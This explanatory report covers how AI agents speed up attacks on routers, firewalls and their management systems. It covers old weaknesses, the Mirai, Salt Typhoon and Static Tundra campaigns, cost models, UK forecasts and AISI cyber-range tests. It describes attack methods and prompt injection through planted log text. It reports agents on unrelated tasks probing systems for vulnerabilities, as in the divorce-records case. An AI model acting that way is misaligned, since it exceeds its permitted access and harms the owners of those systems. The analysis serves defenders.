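# How AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks on network infrastructure and management systems

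## Network devices, their management systems and their long-standing weaknesses

Network infrastructure is the equipment that carries and filters traffic between computers, mainly routers, switches, firewalls and the gateways that let staff connect from outside. Intelligence services and criminals have been breaking into it for well over a decade, mostly through login pages that anyone on the internet could reach, weak passwords, badly configured protocols and software flaws that already had a patch. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Agents can now do much of the work of these attacks with little human help. To judge whether they only speed up the old attacks or also bring new ones, readers need to know fairly exactly how the old attacks worked, including how much of the work still needed a person.

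### The devices and how administrators manage them

A router joins networks together and forwards each packet of data towards its destination. A firewall sits at the boundary of a network and passes or blocks traffic according to rules the owner has set. A virtual private network (VPN) gateway gives people outside the building an encrypted tunnel to the network inside. *Security Considerations for Edge Devices*, a Canadian government guide, gives the example of a laptop connecting to its organisation's network. *Mitigation Strategies for Edge Devices*, a practitioners' guide, lists all three among the most common edge devices, which are network devices that face the internet. Their job requires this exposure, since a firewall protects a company's payroll server, for example, by sitting between it and the internet.

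Each network device has a management interface, the login page or protocol through which an administrator changes its settings. *BOD 23-02*, a June 2023 order to federal agencies from CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, defines it as an interface meant only for authorised users doing administrative work "on a device, a group of devices, or the network itself". An administrator can log in to three devices one at a time, but a telephone company with thousands needs management systems, which are programs that configure, monitor or back up many devices from one place. It usually also needs a central server that checks administrators' passwords for all the devices. CISA said it issued the order because attackers had moved to network devices as organisations got better at monitoring their laptops and servers.

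### What control of one router yields

The configuration file, the text in which a device stores its settings, is often the first thing an intruder takes. Cisco Talos, the router maker's threat research group, investigated break-ins at US telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. In numerous cases, it found that Salt Typhoon had copied these files out of the network. The files often held passwords for remote management, along with local account passwords encrypted so weakly that an attacker could decrypt them offline. They also named the device's connections, which helps an attacker work out what is upstream and downstream of it.

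Many routers have a built-in function for copying the traffic that passes through them, which engineers use to trace faults. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries, describes intruders using that function to record administrators' logins. They also changed settings so that a device sent login attempts to a server the intruders controlled. An administrator's password is much more useful to an intruder than access to a single router, because it usually works on many others.

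A compromised router also helps an attacker spread to other machines, which is called lateral movement. Neighbouring devices accept connections from the router that they would refuse from an unknown machine, and defenders are less likely to find those connections suspicious. Cisco Talos saw Salt Typhoon use one telecom company's device solely to reach a device at another. Management systems make lateral movement easier still, because they hold working credentials for all the equipment they manage. The agencies found intruders using the service accounts of configuration-backup software to list and enter other equipment, and using the victims' own monitoring tools to follow changes to the routers.

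### Four old weaknesses

An exposed management interface is one that anybody on the public internet can reach. Most manufacturers designed these interfaces for a separate management network, so exposure is generally a configuration mistake, or a convenience for someone working remotely that nobody later removed. CISA gave federal agencies 14 days from discovery to either take the interface off the internet or put a separate checkpoint in front of it that decides who may connect. CISA prefers the checkpoint, and requires it to be separate from the interface because a flaw that lets an attacker skip the login would also defeat a control inside the login page. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 23-02 Implementation Guidance* accepts, for example, a "jump box", a single machine on the management network through which every administrator has to pass.

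Weak or reused credentials are the next weakness, and they are much more dangerous where a password alone is enough to log in. Devices arrive with default passwords, administrators repeat one local account across many machines, and older storage formats let anyone with the configuration file recover the password. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that intruders routinely get in with "cisco" as both username and password. The fix is a strong, unique password for each local account, modern password storage, and a central login that also requires a second factor, such as a code or a hardware key. Local accounts are then kept only for emergencies, and any use of one should raise an alert. In the FortiGate firewall campaign of early 2026, an attacker who relied heavily on AI needed only exposed interfaces and password-only logins.

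Several management protocols are weak points because they are outdated or misconfigured. One is the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which lets a central system read a device's status and, if the owner permits it, change its settings. Versions 1 and 2 protect this access with a shared password called a community string, which crosses the network unencrypted and which many owners leave at "public" or "private". SNMP also accepts requests without first setting up a session, so a sender can forge its source address to get past a list of permitted addresses. Version 3 adds proper authentication and encryption. NSA's *Reducing the Risk of Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP) Abuse* (2026) recommends using only version 3, restricting what each account can read or write, and moving SNMP traffic to a separate management network. The NSA first issued this advice in January 2017 and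 reissued it in July 2026 with slightly updated wording.

Telnet, an early protocol for logging in to a machine remotely, sends everything unencrypted, including passwords. The fix is to turn it off and use an encrypted replacement. Smart Install is a Cisco feature that lets a new switch collect its software and settings from another device without anyone logging in. This is useful during installation but dangerous if the feature stays on afterwards, so the fix is to disable it.

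Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. In the protocol's basic form, a router accepts a neighbour's announcement without checking that the neighbour is entitled to make it, so a false announcement, whether malicious or mistyped, can divert traffic to the wrong network. The main remedy is origin validation, in which the holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other providers reject announcements that contradict the record. This checks where a route starts but not the rest of its path. It also does little to stop an intruder who already administers a router and can edit its routes, as NSA, CISA and FBI describe Salt Typhoon doing.

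The last of the four weaknesses is unpatched known vulnerabilities. A known vulnerability is a software flaw listed in a public catalogue. It normally has an identifier, called a CVE number, and a patch. CISA also keeps a shorter list, the KEV catalogue, of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Owners put off patching routers partly because it can interrupt traffic for everyone behind them, and manufacturers eventually stop writing patches for old models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026) lists, among other flaws, one with a CVE number from 2008 that affects only devices Cisco no longer supports. Owners can address the problem by installing updates, switching off the vulnerable feature where no update exists, and replacing equipment that is no longer supported.

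### Mirai: how far a fixed script could go

In 2016 a fairly simple program called Mirai showed how much damage attackers could do with default passwords, without skilled work on each victim. It built a botnet, a collection of hijacked devices under one operator's command, mostly from cameras, video recorders, home routers and printers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs the botnet's growth from a block of 4.7 million monitored internet addresses, decoy devices, the program's source code and records from its victims.

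Each device infected with Mirai contacted internet addresses more or less at random, looking for Telnet services. When it found a login prompt, it tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. If one worked, the infected device reported the address and password to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the version of Mirai that suited the new device. The newly infected device then began scanning too.

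On each visit to a device, Mirai tried ten logins from a list of 62 username and password pairs. If every pair was equally likely to come up, each visit had roughly a one-in-six chance of guessing the login of a device whose password was on the list. Repeated visits from a growing number of infected machines raised that chance to about four in five after ten visits. Antonakakis and colleagues measured nearly 65,000 infections in the first 20 hours, then a steady population of 200,000 to 300,000, and a peak of about 600,000. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* dates the peak to the end of November 2016, with the number falling to about 100,000 by the end of the following February. The operators used the botnet to flood websites and internet services with traffic, and one of the early floods exceeded 600 gigabits per second, among the largest on record at the time.

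So mass attacks on network devices did not require AI. Mirai could not adapt to a device that did not fit its routine, and it moved on if none of its password guesses worked. Only people adapted the attacks. After the source code became public on 30 September 2016, rival operators wrote dozens of variants with new password lists and support for more protocols. One variant added an attack on the remote-management protocol of home routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom in late November, about two months after the release.

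### Salt Typhoon and Static Tundra: skilled people inside routers

Salt Typhoon's operators, by contrast, were patient and understood telecom networks well. Published figures for the campaign measure different things. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that at least nine US telecom and broadband providers were breached, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. According to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025), the FBI also notified at least 600 organisations that the group "had interest in their systems", which is much weaker than a confirmed breach. The figure of more than 200 US organisations in TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (2025) also counts targets. The FBI's cyber chief dated the start of the campaign to 2019 or earlier, while the joint advisory published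 the same week dates it to 2021 or earlier.

Cisco Talos and government agencies differ on how the group got in. Talos found that the attackers had used valid stolen logins in every incident it investigated except one, where they had probably exploited the Smart Install flaw that Cisco patched in 2018. It could not confirm reports that they had exploited three other Cisco flaws. NSA, CISA and FBI, drawing on investigations in many countries, instead reported that the group had "considerable success" with known vulnerabilities, and listed flaws in products from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. Cisco has an interest in blaming passwords, but it also examined a narrower set of cases, and the agencies call initial access a critical gap in what they know. Most importantly for this report, neither Talos nor the agencies found that the group had used a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit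 before any patch exists.

Salt Typhoon's operators showed their skill after they had gained entry. They worked across equipment from several makers and wrote a tool that recorded traffic on a remote router through a chain of intermediate devices. The tool also tried to erase the logs along the way. The operators broke into administrators' accounts and mail servers to watch for signs that anyone had noticed them, and in one network they kept their access for more than three years. They also reached several carriers' wiretap systems, which hold requests for court-ordered surveillance.

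Static Tundra is Cisco Talos's name for a Russian group that it links to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. Its approach falls between Mirai's and Salt Typhoon's. Since at least 2021 the group has exploited the same 2018 Smart Install flaw to collect configuration files in bulk, to use later as Russian priorities change. Talos thinks, with moderate confidence, that the group does this with its own automated tool and a prepared list of addresses, probably taken from public internet scans. In August 2025 the FBI reported that over the previous year the group had collected configuration files from thousands of devices associated with US organisations, and had altered some devices so it could get back in. By July 2026 the group was still active, and NSA, CISA and FBI described its main method as scanning for SNMP with default or common passwords and said it exploited software flaws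 only occasionally.

The group automated the theft, then followed up on only some of the networks. Thousands of configuration files are of little use until somebody reads them, works out which organisation each belongs to and decides which networks to pursue. Nobody outside the group knows how it divides this work, but reading and choosing probably took far more human time than stealing the files. Language models handle both of those tasks well.

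### What an agent adds to a script

A script follows instructions its author fixed in advance. It may contain branches, as Mirai did when it picked the right software for each device, but the author had to foresee every one. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with memory and tools that runs in a continuous loop of planning, acting and reflecting on what happened. The survey's scale of autonomy puts software that uses tools by preset logic one level below goal-driven systems that need little oversight, and two levels below systems that plan and learn continuously. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and loop is called the harness, and much of what an agent can do depends on it.

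A script that expects a Cisco configuration will stop or record a failure if a router from a manufacturer new to the attacker returns text in an unknown format. An agent can read the text, recognise the manufacturer, notice that an account password is in a weak format and that one connection is labelled with the name of a backup server, and make that server its next target. If no existing program can read the format, the agent can write one. Competent intruders already did each of these steps by hand. At the time of Mirai, a programmer had to release a new variant for everyone to make this kind of adjustment, whereas an agent can make it for one device during the attack.

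An agent is more flexible than a script, but it costs more to run per target than Mirai's simple code, can misread what it finds, and may persist with an approach that isn't working. A script is still better for trying 62 default passwords on every address on the internet. Agents have the advantage when targets are too varied for a script and too numerous, or too unimportant, to justify a skilled person's time.

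### Measuring speed

Claims that attacks have become faster can refer to several intervals. Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation, and is negative if exploitation came first. Time to patch is the time from a patch's release to its installation on a device. Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first access to their first move to another machine. This is roughly how long defenders have to contain a break-in before it spreads beyond one device.

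Suppose a firewall maker discloses a flaw and releases the patch on the same day. Attackers first exploit the flaw 5 days later (the time to exploit), and a company installs the patch 30 days after its release (the time to patch). For 25 days, the company is exposed to an attack already in use. If attackers had instead started 10 days before disclosure, the time to exploit would be −10 days and the company would have been exposed for 40 days, including 10 that no patching policy could have prevented because the patch had not been released.

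Measured time to exploit depends on when someone detects the first attack. Published figures can therefore overstate how long attackers took, and better detection can make attackers look faster when they are not. Average time to patch also misleads, because it hides devices left unpatched for years. A device that still had the Smart Install flaw in 2025 had gone seven years without an available patch being applied. If attackers learn to exploit new flaws in hours instead of weeks, that hurts organisations that patch within weeks, but it makes hardly any difference to the owner of that device, whose safety already depended on attackers not having targeted it.

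### Telling a faster attack from a new one

An attack counts as acceleration if it exploits an old weakness by an old method, only faster, more cheaply or against more targets. It belongs to a new attack class if it could not exist without an AI system, either to reason for the attacker during the attack or to serve as the target. This distinction is hard to apply because every intrusion by an agent involves a model reasoning during the attack. A workable test is whether a competent human team with enough time could have done the same thing without the model. If so, the attack is acceleration.

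Default SNMP passwords are an old weakness, but an AI assistant that summarises firewall logs introduces a new one, because an attacker can plant text in the logs that the assistant treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it only affects networks that have an AI system.

An agent that tries common passwords on exposed login pages is repeating what Mirai did. Malware that has no fixed plan and consults a model at each step about the machine it has infected is more plausibly new. Whether it is new still depends on whether a human operator with a remote connection could have made the same decisions, and whether the malware works in places no operator could have reached.

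Until recently, a person always intended the break-in. *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during pre-release testing. In some recent incidents, the agents were doing ordinary tasks unrelated to security. One agent looking for Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for vulnerabilities as another way to get the records. Jack Cable, who co-wrote a report on such incidents, called the hacks "quite rudimentary", and many of them involved public websites and databases rather than network equipment such as a telephone company's routers.

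The attacker in the divorce-records case was new, but the techniques were old and, as far as anyone has reported, so were the weaknesses. Although a person could have done all of it by hand, none decided to, so defenders have no motive or list of likely targets to reason from. The remedies are the same as before. Sabin lists closing exposed services, replacing leaked credentials, patching known flaws and limiting access.

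## What economic models and official forecasts predict

Mirai's operators could try every address on the internet because each attempt took almost no resources, while Salt Typhoon's operators assigned skilled people to telephone companies because those targets were valuable enough to justify the work. A small firm with a slightly unusual firewall was fairly safe because automated attacks weren't adapted to it and skilled attackers had little to gain from it. The argument that agents will change this is mainly economic, and researchers were making it before there were many agent attacks to study.

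### When a target is worth attacking

An attacker tries a target when the chance of success times the payoff exceeds the cost of the attempt. As a made-up example, suppose breaking into a dental practice with an unusual firewall would earn a criminal $2,000. A skilled intruder has an even chance of getting in but needs $3,000 worth of time, so the attempt loses $2,000 on average. A script costs a fraction of a cent to run but never works because it doesn't fit the firewall. An agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds one time in twenty brings in $100 on average, for a profit of $80.

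The agent in this example is ten times worse at breaking in than the person, but its operator can profit from any target worth more than $400, while the person needs one worth more than $6,000. Targets worth between $400 and $6,000 have therefore become profitable to attack, even though their own networks haven't changed.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that agents don't need to be expert hackers, because attackers already accept repeated failure. But the paper goes too far when it describes an extra attempt as costing almost nothing. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of $168 to break into a simulated company network (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At that price, the dental practice is worth attacking only if at least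 about one attempt in twelve succeeds.

Rarity has also protected some equipment. Taking a device's software apart, finding a flaw and writing reliable code to exploit it costs about the same whether a hundred organisations own the device or a million. Attackers therefore concentrate on widely used products, as Zhuo and colleagues explain. Suppose this work costs $30,000 in expert time, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success is worth $500. The attacker earns an average of $50 per device and needs 600 devices to break even. If an agent cuts the cost of the initial work to $1,000, 20 devices are enough. For an old router model that a few dozen factories still use, that cut matters more than the cost of each attempt.

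These predictions all assume that a shortage of skilled labour held attackers back. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that it did, because vulnerable companies far outnumber the people trained to attack them. They cite Conti, a ransomware group that advertised vacancies requiring considerable training, and a 2017 finding that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Conti's vacancies suggest that it wanted more trained staff, but other shortages may also have limited it.

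Somebody still has to turn a break-in into money, which for ransomware means negotiating with the victim and moving the payment. If people still do that work, agents could produce more break-ins than those people can handle, much as Static Tundra collected more configuration files than it followed up. A glut of stolen logins would also lower their price. Murphy and Stone add the risk of arrest, which keeps attacks below the level that profit alone would suggest. Investigators often identify intruders by their habits, such as reusing malware or building exploits in a recognisable way. An agent that writes new code for each victim may leave fewer of these traces, though nobody has measured this.

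The rule also fits criminals better than spies. Salt Typhoon wanted intelligence, and no plausible fall in costs would have made US telecom companies more attractive to it. A state group with AI agents would more likely use the time it saved to attack second-tier targets, such as regional broadband providers.

Murphy and Stone call the organisations most at risk "trailing-edge". These organisations run old software, have few security staff and are slow to patch, which was often a reasonable choice while attackers ignored them. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. They don't give the sample size, and businesses with an update policy may not have followed it. But if the figures are roughly right, most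 British businesses had no policy of updating within two weeks.

### How attack and defence scale

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their investment. It uses a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a $1 million defence, the balance is one third. A higher number means an easier attack. Some earlier definitions treated this ratio as a constant, but Garfinkel and Dafoe let it vary with the size of the budgets.

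One paper models attacks on undiscovered software flaws and finds that rising investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels of investment, each side finds only a few of the flaws, and the attacker can use any that the defender missed. At high levels, the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving few that only the attacker knows about. The paper compares this to a border wall. Finishing the wall is worth much more than twice as much as building half of it, because an attacker can walk round half a wall.

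A calculation simpler than their model shows the same pattern. It assumes that a program contains ten flaws and that each side finds any given flaw with the same probability *x*, independently of the other. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))¹⁰. The attacker succeeds 61% of the time when *x* is 10%, 94% when it is 50%, and 9% when it is 99%. The two sides are equally good in each case, so the change comes entirely from how thoroughly they both search.

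Nobody knows how many flaws remain in router software, so nobody knows where it sits on this curve. Murphy and Stone also point out that real software keeps changing, and that even security fixes can introduce new flaws. They mainly object that the theory assumes defenders respond to danger by investing more, which trailing-edge organisations mostly don't do.

The objection is stronger for network devices. In the toy program, the defender closes a flaw by finding it. But when a router maker finds a flaw in its own product, it publishes a patch that each owner then has to install. Attackers can also use the patch to work out roughly where the flaw is. A manufacturer that uses AI to find ten times as many flaws may make its future products much safer while leaving owners who never patch with ten times as many known vulnerabilities.

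### The patching race

Once a patch is out, owners race to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Suppose every unpatched device has the same chance of being patched on a given day, however long its owner has waited. If owners patch half of the remaining devices every *h* days, the share still unpatched after *t* days is ½ raised to the power *t*/*h*.

In internet-wide measurements, *h*, the time owners take to patch half of the remaining vulnerable devices, is 43 days. At that rate, 62% of devices are still unpatched if attackers begin exploiting the flaw on day 30, and 97% if they begin on day 2. If owners instead patched half of the remaining devices every 3 days, as they might if regulators set a three-day deadline and half of the owners met it, 0.1% would be unpatched on day 30 and 63% on day 2.

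Fast patching almost eliminates the problem when attackers take a month to begin exploitation. When they begin on day 2, 63% of the fast patchers' devices are still open to attack, but most won't stay open for long. The average device is then exposed for about 2.7 days with fast patching and about 60 days with slow patching. How much that helps depends on how quickly attackers reach their targets. If they need weeks, most of the fast patchers' open devices will be patched in time, but if they can reach every device on the first day, hardly any will. Agents could therefore harm defenders both by having an exploit ready earlier and by working through the list of targets faster.

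The assumption of a constant patching rate is convenient but almost certainly false, because some owners install updates automatically, others wait for a maintenance window, and others have forgotten they own the device. In the table, half of the devices are still patched by the same dates, but the pattern of patching before and after those dates varies.

| How owners patch | Half done by day 43, exploitation from day 30 | Half done by day 43, exploitation from day 2 | Half done by day 3, exploitation from day 30 | Half done by day 3, exploitation from day 2 |
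|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 62% open | 97% open | 0.1% open | 63% open |
| A fifth never patch | 60% | 96% | 20% | 62% |
| A fifth patch on the day of release | 58% | 78% | 0.7% | 58% |
| Nobody patches in the first two days | 62% | 100% | under 0.1% | 100% |

The biggest change is in the second row, where a fifth of owners never patch. The share of devices left open rises from 0.1% to 20%, and no improvement by the other owners can bring it below that. Automatic updates also help, cutting the share open on day 2 from 97% to 78% among owners who are otherwise slow to patch. In the last row, careful organisations that test every patch for a couple of days before installing it still have all their devices open when an attacker arrives on day 2.

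The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 on financial risk, warned in August 2026 that faster patching could itself cause failures if firms can't test and recover safely at that pace (reported in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). For example, a faulty patch could take down a bank's firewall and cause some of the same disruption as an attack.

An owner who takes a management interface off the internet mostly avoids having to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Outsiders can't exploit a flaw in a login page they can't load, whether the owner patches it on day 1 or day 400, though an attacker already inside the network still can. A VPN gateway is harder to protect this way because staff outside the building have to be able to reach it.

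Weak passwords also fall outside the race, because they have no disclosure date and no patch. A device whose password is "cisco" is vulnerable from the day somebody sets that password until the day somebody changes it. Agents would affect this only through the cost rule, by making it worthwhile to try more guesses against more kinds of device.

### British forecasts before 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published a series of forecasts about AI and hacking since January 2024. They are unusually useful because they contain dates and use fixed terms for probability. On the UK intelligence community's yardstick, "almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, a "realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "unlikely" 25 to 35%, and a "remote chance" 5% or less. "Unlikely" is therefore weaker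 than it sounds, since around three in ten events given that label will happen if the forecasters use it correctly.

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC expected AI to improve existing techniques over the following two years, above all the writing of deceptive emails. It rated the help novices would get as significant for tricking people and moderate for making malware and exploits. For lateral movement through a network, it expected minimal help for skilled groups and none for novices. It expected finding flaws, building exploits and moving through a network to keep depending on human expertise.

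The NCSC also thought it highly likely that AI would give owners less time to patch, because attackers would find vulnerable devices more quickly. This is the second kind of harm in the patching race, and the NCSC identified it before AI agents could do much. Its whole assessment was based on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough in AI during the period, which it wrote needed regular review.

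The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. By then the agency thought the most significant development would be the use of AI to find and exploit software flaws. It noted that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and considered it almost certain that AI would shorten this further and increase the volume of attacks on systems without up-to-date patches. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it expected a growing divide between systems that kept up with the threat and a large number that didn't.

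In the best-known judgement of its 2025 forecast, the NCSC said AI would highly likely lead to more intrusions, and more damaging ones, by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". It also described AI systems themselves as an additional way in, for example through prompt injection, and said attackers would almost certainly use it. The two statements are consistent if the first is about AI as the attacker's tool and the second is about AI as the target. Quoting only the first makes the NCSC sound less concerned about new kinds of attack than it was.

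The NCSC also judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" up to 2027, because skilled people would need to stay involved. Later events have cast more doubt on this judgement than on any other.

### What changed in 2026

New models and tests soon made the earlier forecasts look cautious. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models, found that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Over the 19 months from May 2025 to December 2026, an eight-month doubling time gives roughly a fivefold increase, and a four-month doubling time about a 27-fold increase. The significance depends on what exactly is doubling, but the compounding alone explains why a two-year forecast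 would be hard to get right.

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform attack and defence within months. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, expected attackers to exploit newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale, but its *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* still recommended existing security controls as the best protection. Britain's Treasury, Bank of England and financial regulator, the FCA, went further, stating that the best models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed and lower cost. Two years earlier, the NCSC had expected exploit-writing to depend on human experts.

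In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The same was still true in early November, when the NCSC launched its annual report. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at scale. He also said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The Linux figure fits either half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, since it could mean that defenders are close to finding every vulnerability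 or that there are many more to find than anybody thought.

Three weeks later the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with agentic frameworks, ready-made harnesses designed for security testing. The agency said the frameworks work faster, search more exhaustively and cost little to run, especially with cheap open models. It had not found them exploiting any new weaknesses. It also described them as noisy and easy to detect, a drawback that the dental-practice example left out and that matters because an attacker detected on the first attempt may not get another.

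The NCSC gave two views of who benefits that seem to conflict. In September David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, but in November its annual report said defenders had the "structural advantage". The views differ partly because people mean different things by an offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists relative spending, the extent of damage and the difficulty of attacking among the meanings in use. Chismon was talking about the near future, in which attackers can run an agent freely but defenders don't yet trust one to change a live network. The annual report argued that defenders have the advantage because they own the network and can alter it, but that advantage depends on their making changes such as patches.

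On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its change of tone was prompted by an AISI test in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, although no way in had been deliberately planted. Earlier NCSC forecasts had assumed that human expertise would remain scarce, but these models did expert work for a few hundred dollars or less.

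KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as warning that the results didn't prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Nobody was defending the simulated network. The NCSC did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. It also considered any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, which would include analyses based on its own May 2025 forecast.

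### Which forecasts can be checked

The forecast that AI would mostly improve old techniques has held up well so far. The NCSC's November findings agree with it, but the agency is assessing its own forecast and sees only the attacks that it detects or that victims report. It also gave no count for its "marked rise", some of which may come from better recognition, since organisations that have recently heard of these frameworks will be looking for them.

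The NCSC's judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 has held up less well. Models can now carry out such an attack on a simulated network, so the NCSC underestimated how quickly the capability would arrive. Only investigations of real intrusions can establish whether criminals or states have done the same against a live, defended organisation. The November attacks don't settle the question, because the agency said the frameworks' tools gave a typical attacker nothing new. "Unlikely" also allows for roughly a three-in-ten chance, so even a clearly wrong forecast wouldn't show that the forecasters had been careless.

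In May 2026, Christopher Koch, an independent researcher, made a more detailed forecast in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026). He describes AI as compressing attacks, meaning that it reduces the time, skill, cost or coordination a step requires. He expected faster use of published vulnerabilities within 6 months, partly autonomous reconnaissance within 6 to 18 months, and criminal services that package whole agent workflows after 18 to 36 months. Something close to that last stage arrived within about six months, although the frameworks the NCSC named began as security-testing tools, not as products for criminals. Koch based his forecast partly on the NCSC's, so their agreement on other points adds little evidence.

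The NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. AISI could test this by running such models on the same simulated network. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC also considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and likely that attackers will by then be exploiting known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. Both predictions need defined terms before anyone can score them. For example, "AI-powered malware" could arguably include malware whose code a criminal tidied up with a chatbot.

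Other forecasts are almost impossible to disprove. A predicted "increase in frequency and intensity" with no starting figure will almost always look correct, because reported attacks tend to rise anyway. The economic models are also hard to test, because nobody has published reliable figures for what an agent's attempt on a real router costs, how often it succeeds or what access is worth to the buyer. Without these figures, the cost rule predicts the direction of change but not whether attacks on small firms will rise by a tenth or a hundredfold. Agreement among experts is no substitute for the figures, particularly when the experts are reading the same few reports.

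The cost rule predicts that attacks will spread to smaller victims and rarer equipment, as well as increase against the popular firewalls that criminals already target. A general rise in hacking would not by itself imply that spread. Operators of honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do, could test the prediction by setting some up to imitate obscure router models. If agents attack only the same few products as everyone else, then either the cost of an attempt hasn't fallen far enough or something other than the cost of labour was protecting the other products.

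## Experiments with agents attacking test networks and live networks

The cost rule depends on how much an agent's attempts cost and how often they succeed. Researchers can measure both on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks, although the results may not hold for a live company. AISI has published results from three ranges. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time taken over one of them from start to finish. By November two models were beating a much harder one in every run they completed.

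AISI estimates how fast hacking ability is growing from shorter tasks, such as taking a program apart to find a flaw. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, then finds the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The tasks are now too easy to measure the best models, and none requires an attacker to keep going across a whole network.

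### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and works through a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI planted the vulnerabilities and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, so the seven that failed averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. For a real company, 18 steps could still be a serious breach, since an intruder can steal files and passwords well before controlling the whole network.

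AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, since two equally good versions would show the newer one at least this far ahead nearly one time in five. The newer version also did better on AISI's other range, which makes luck a less likely explanation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics cited GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of hacking tests as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated how exceptional its model was. That criticism may be fair, but the similar scores also mean that defenders now have two such models to worry about.

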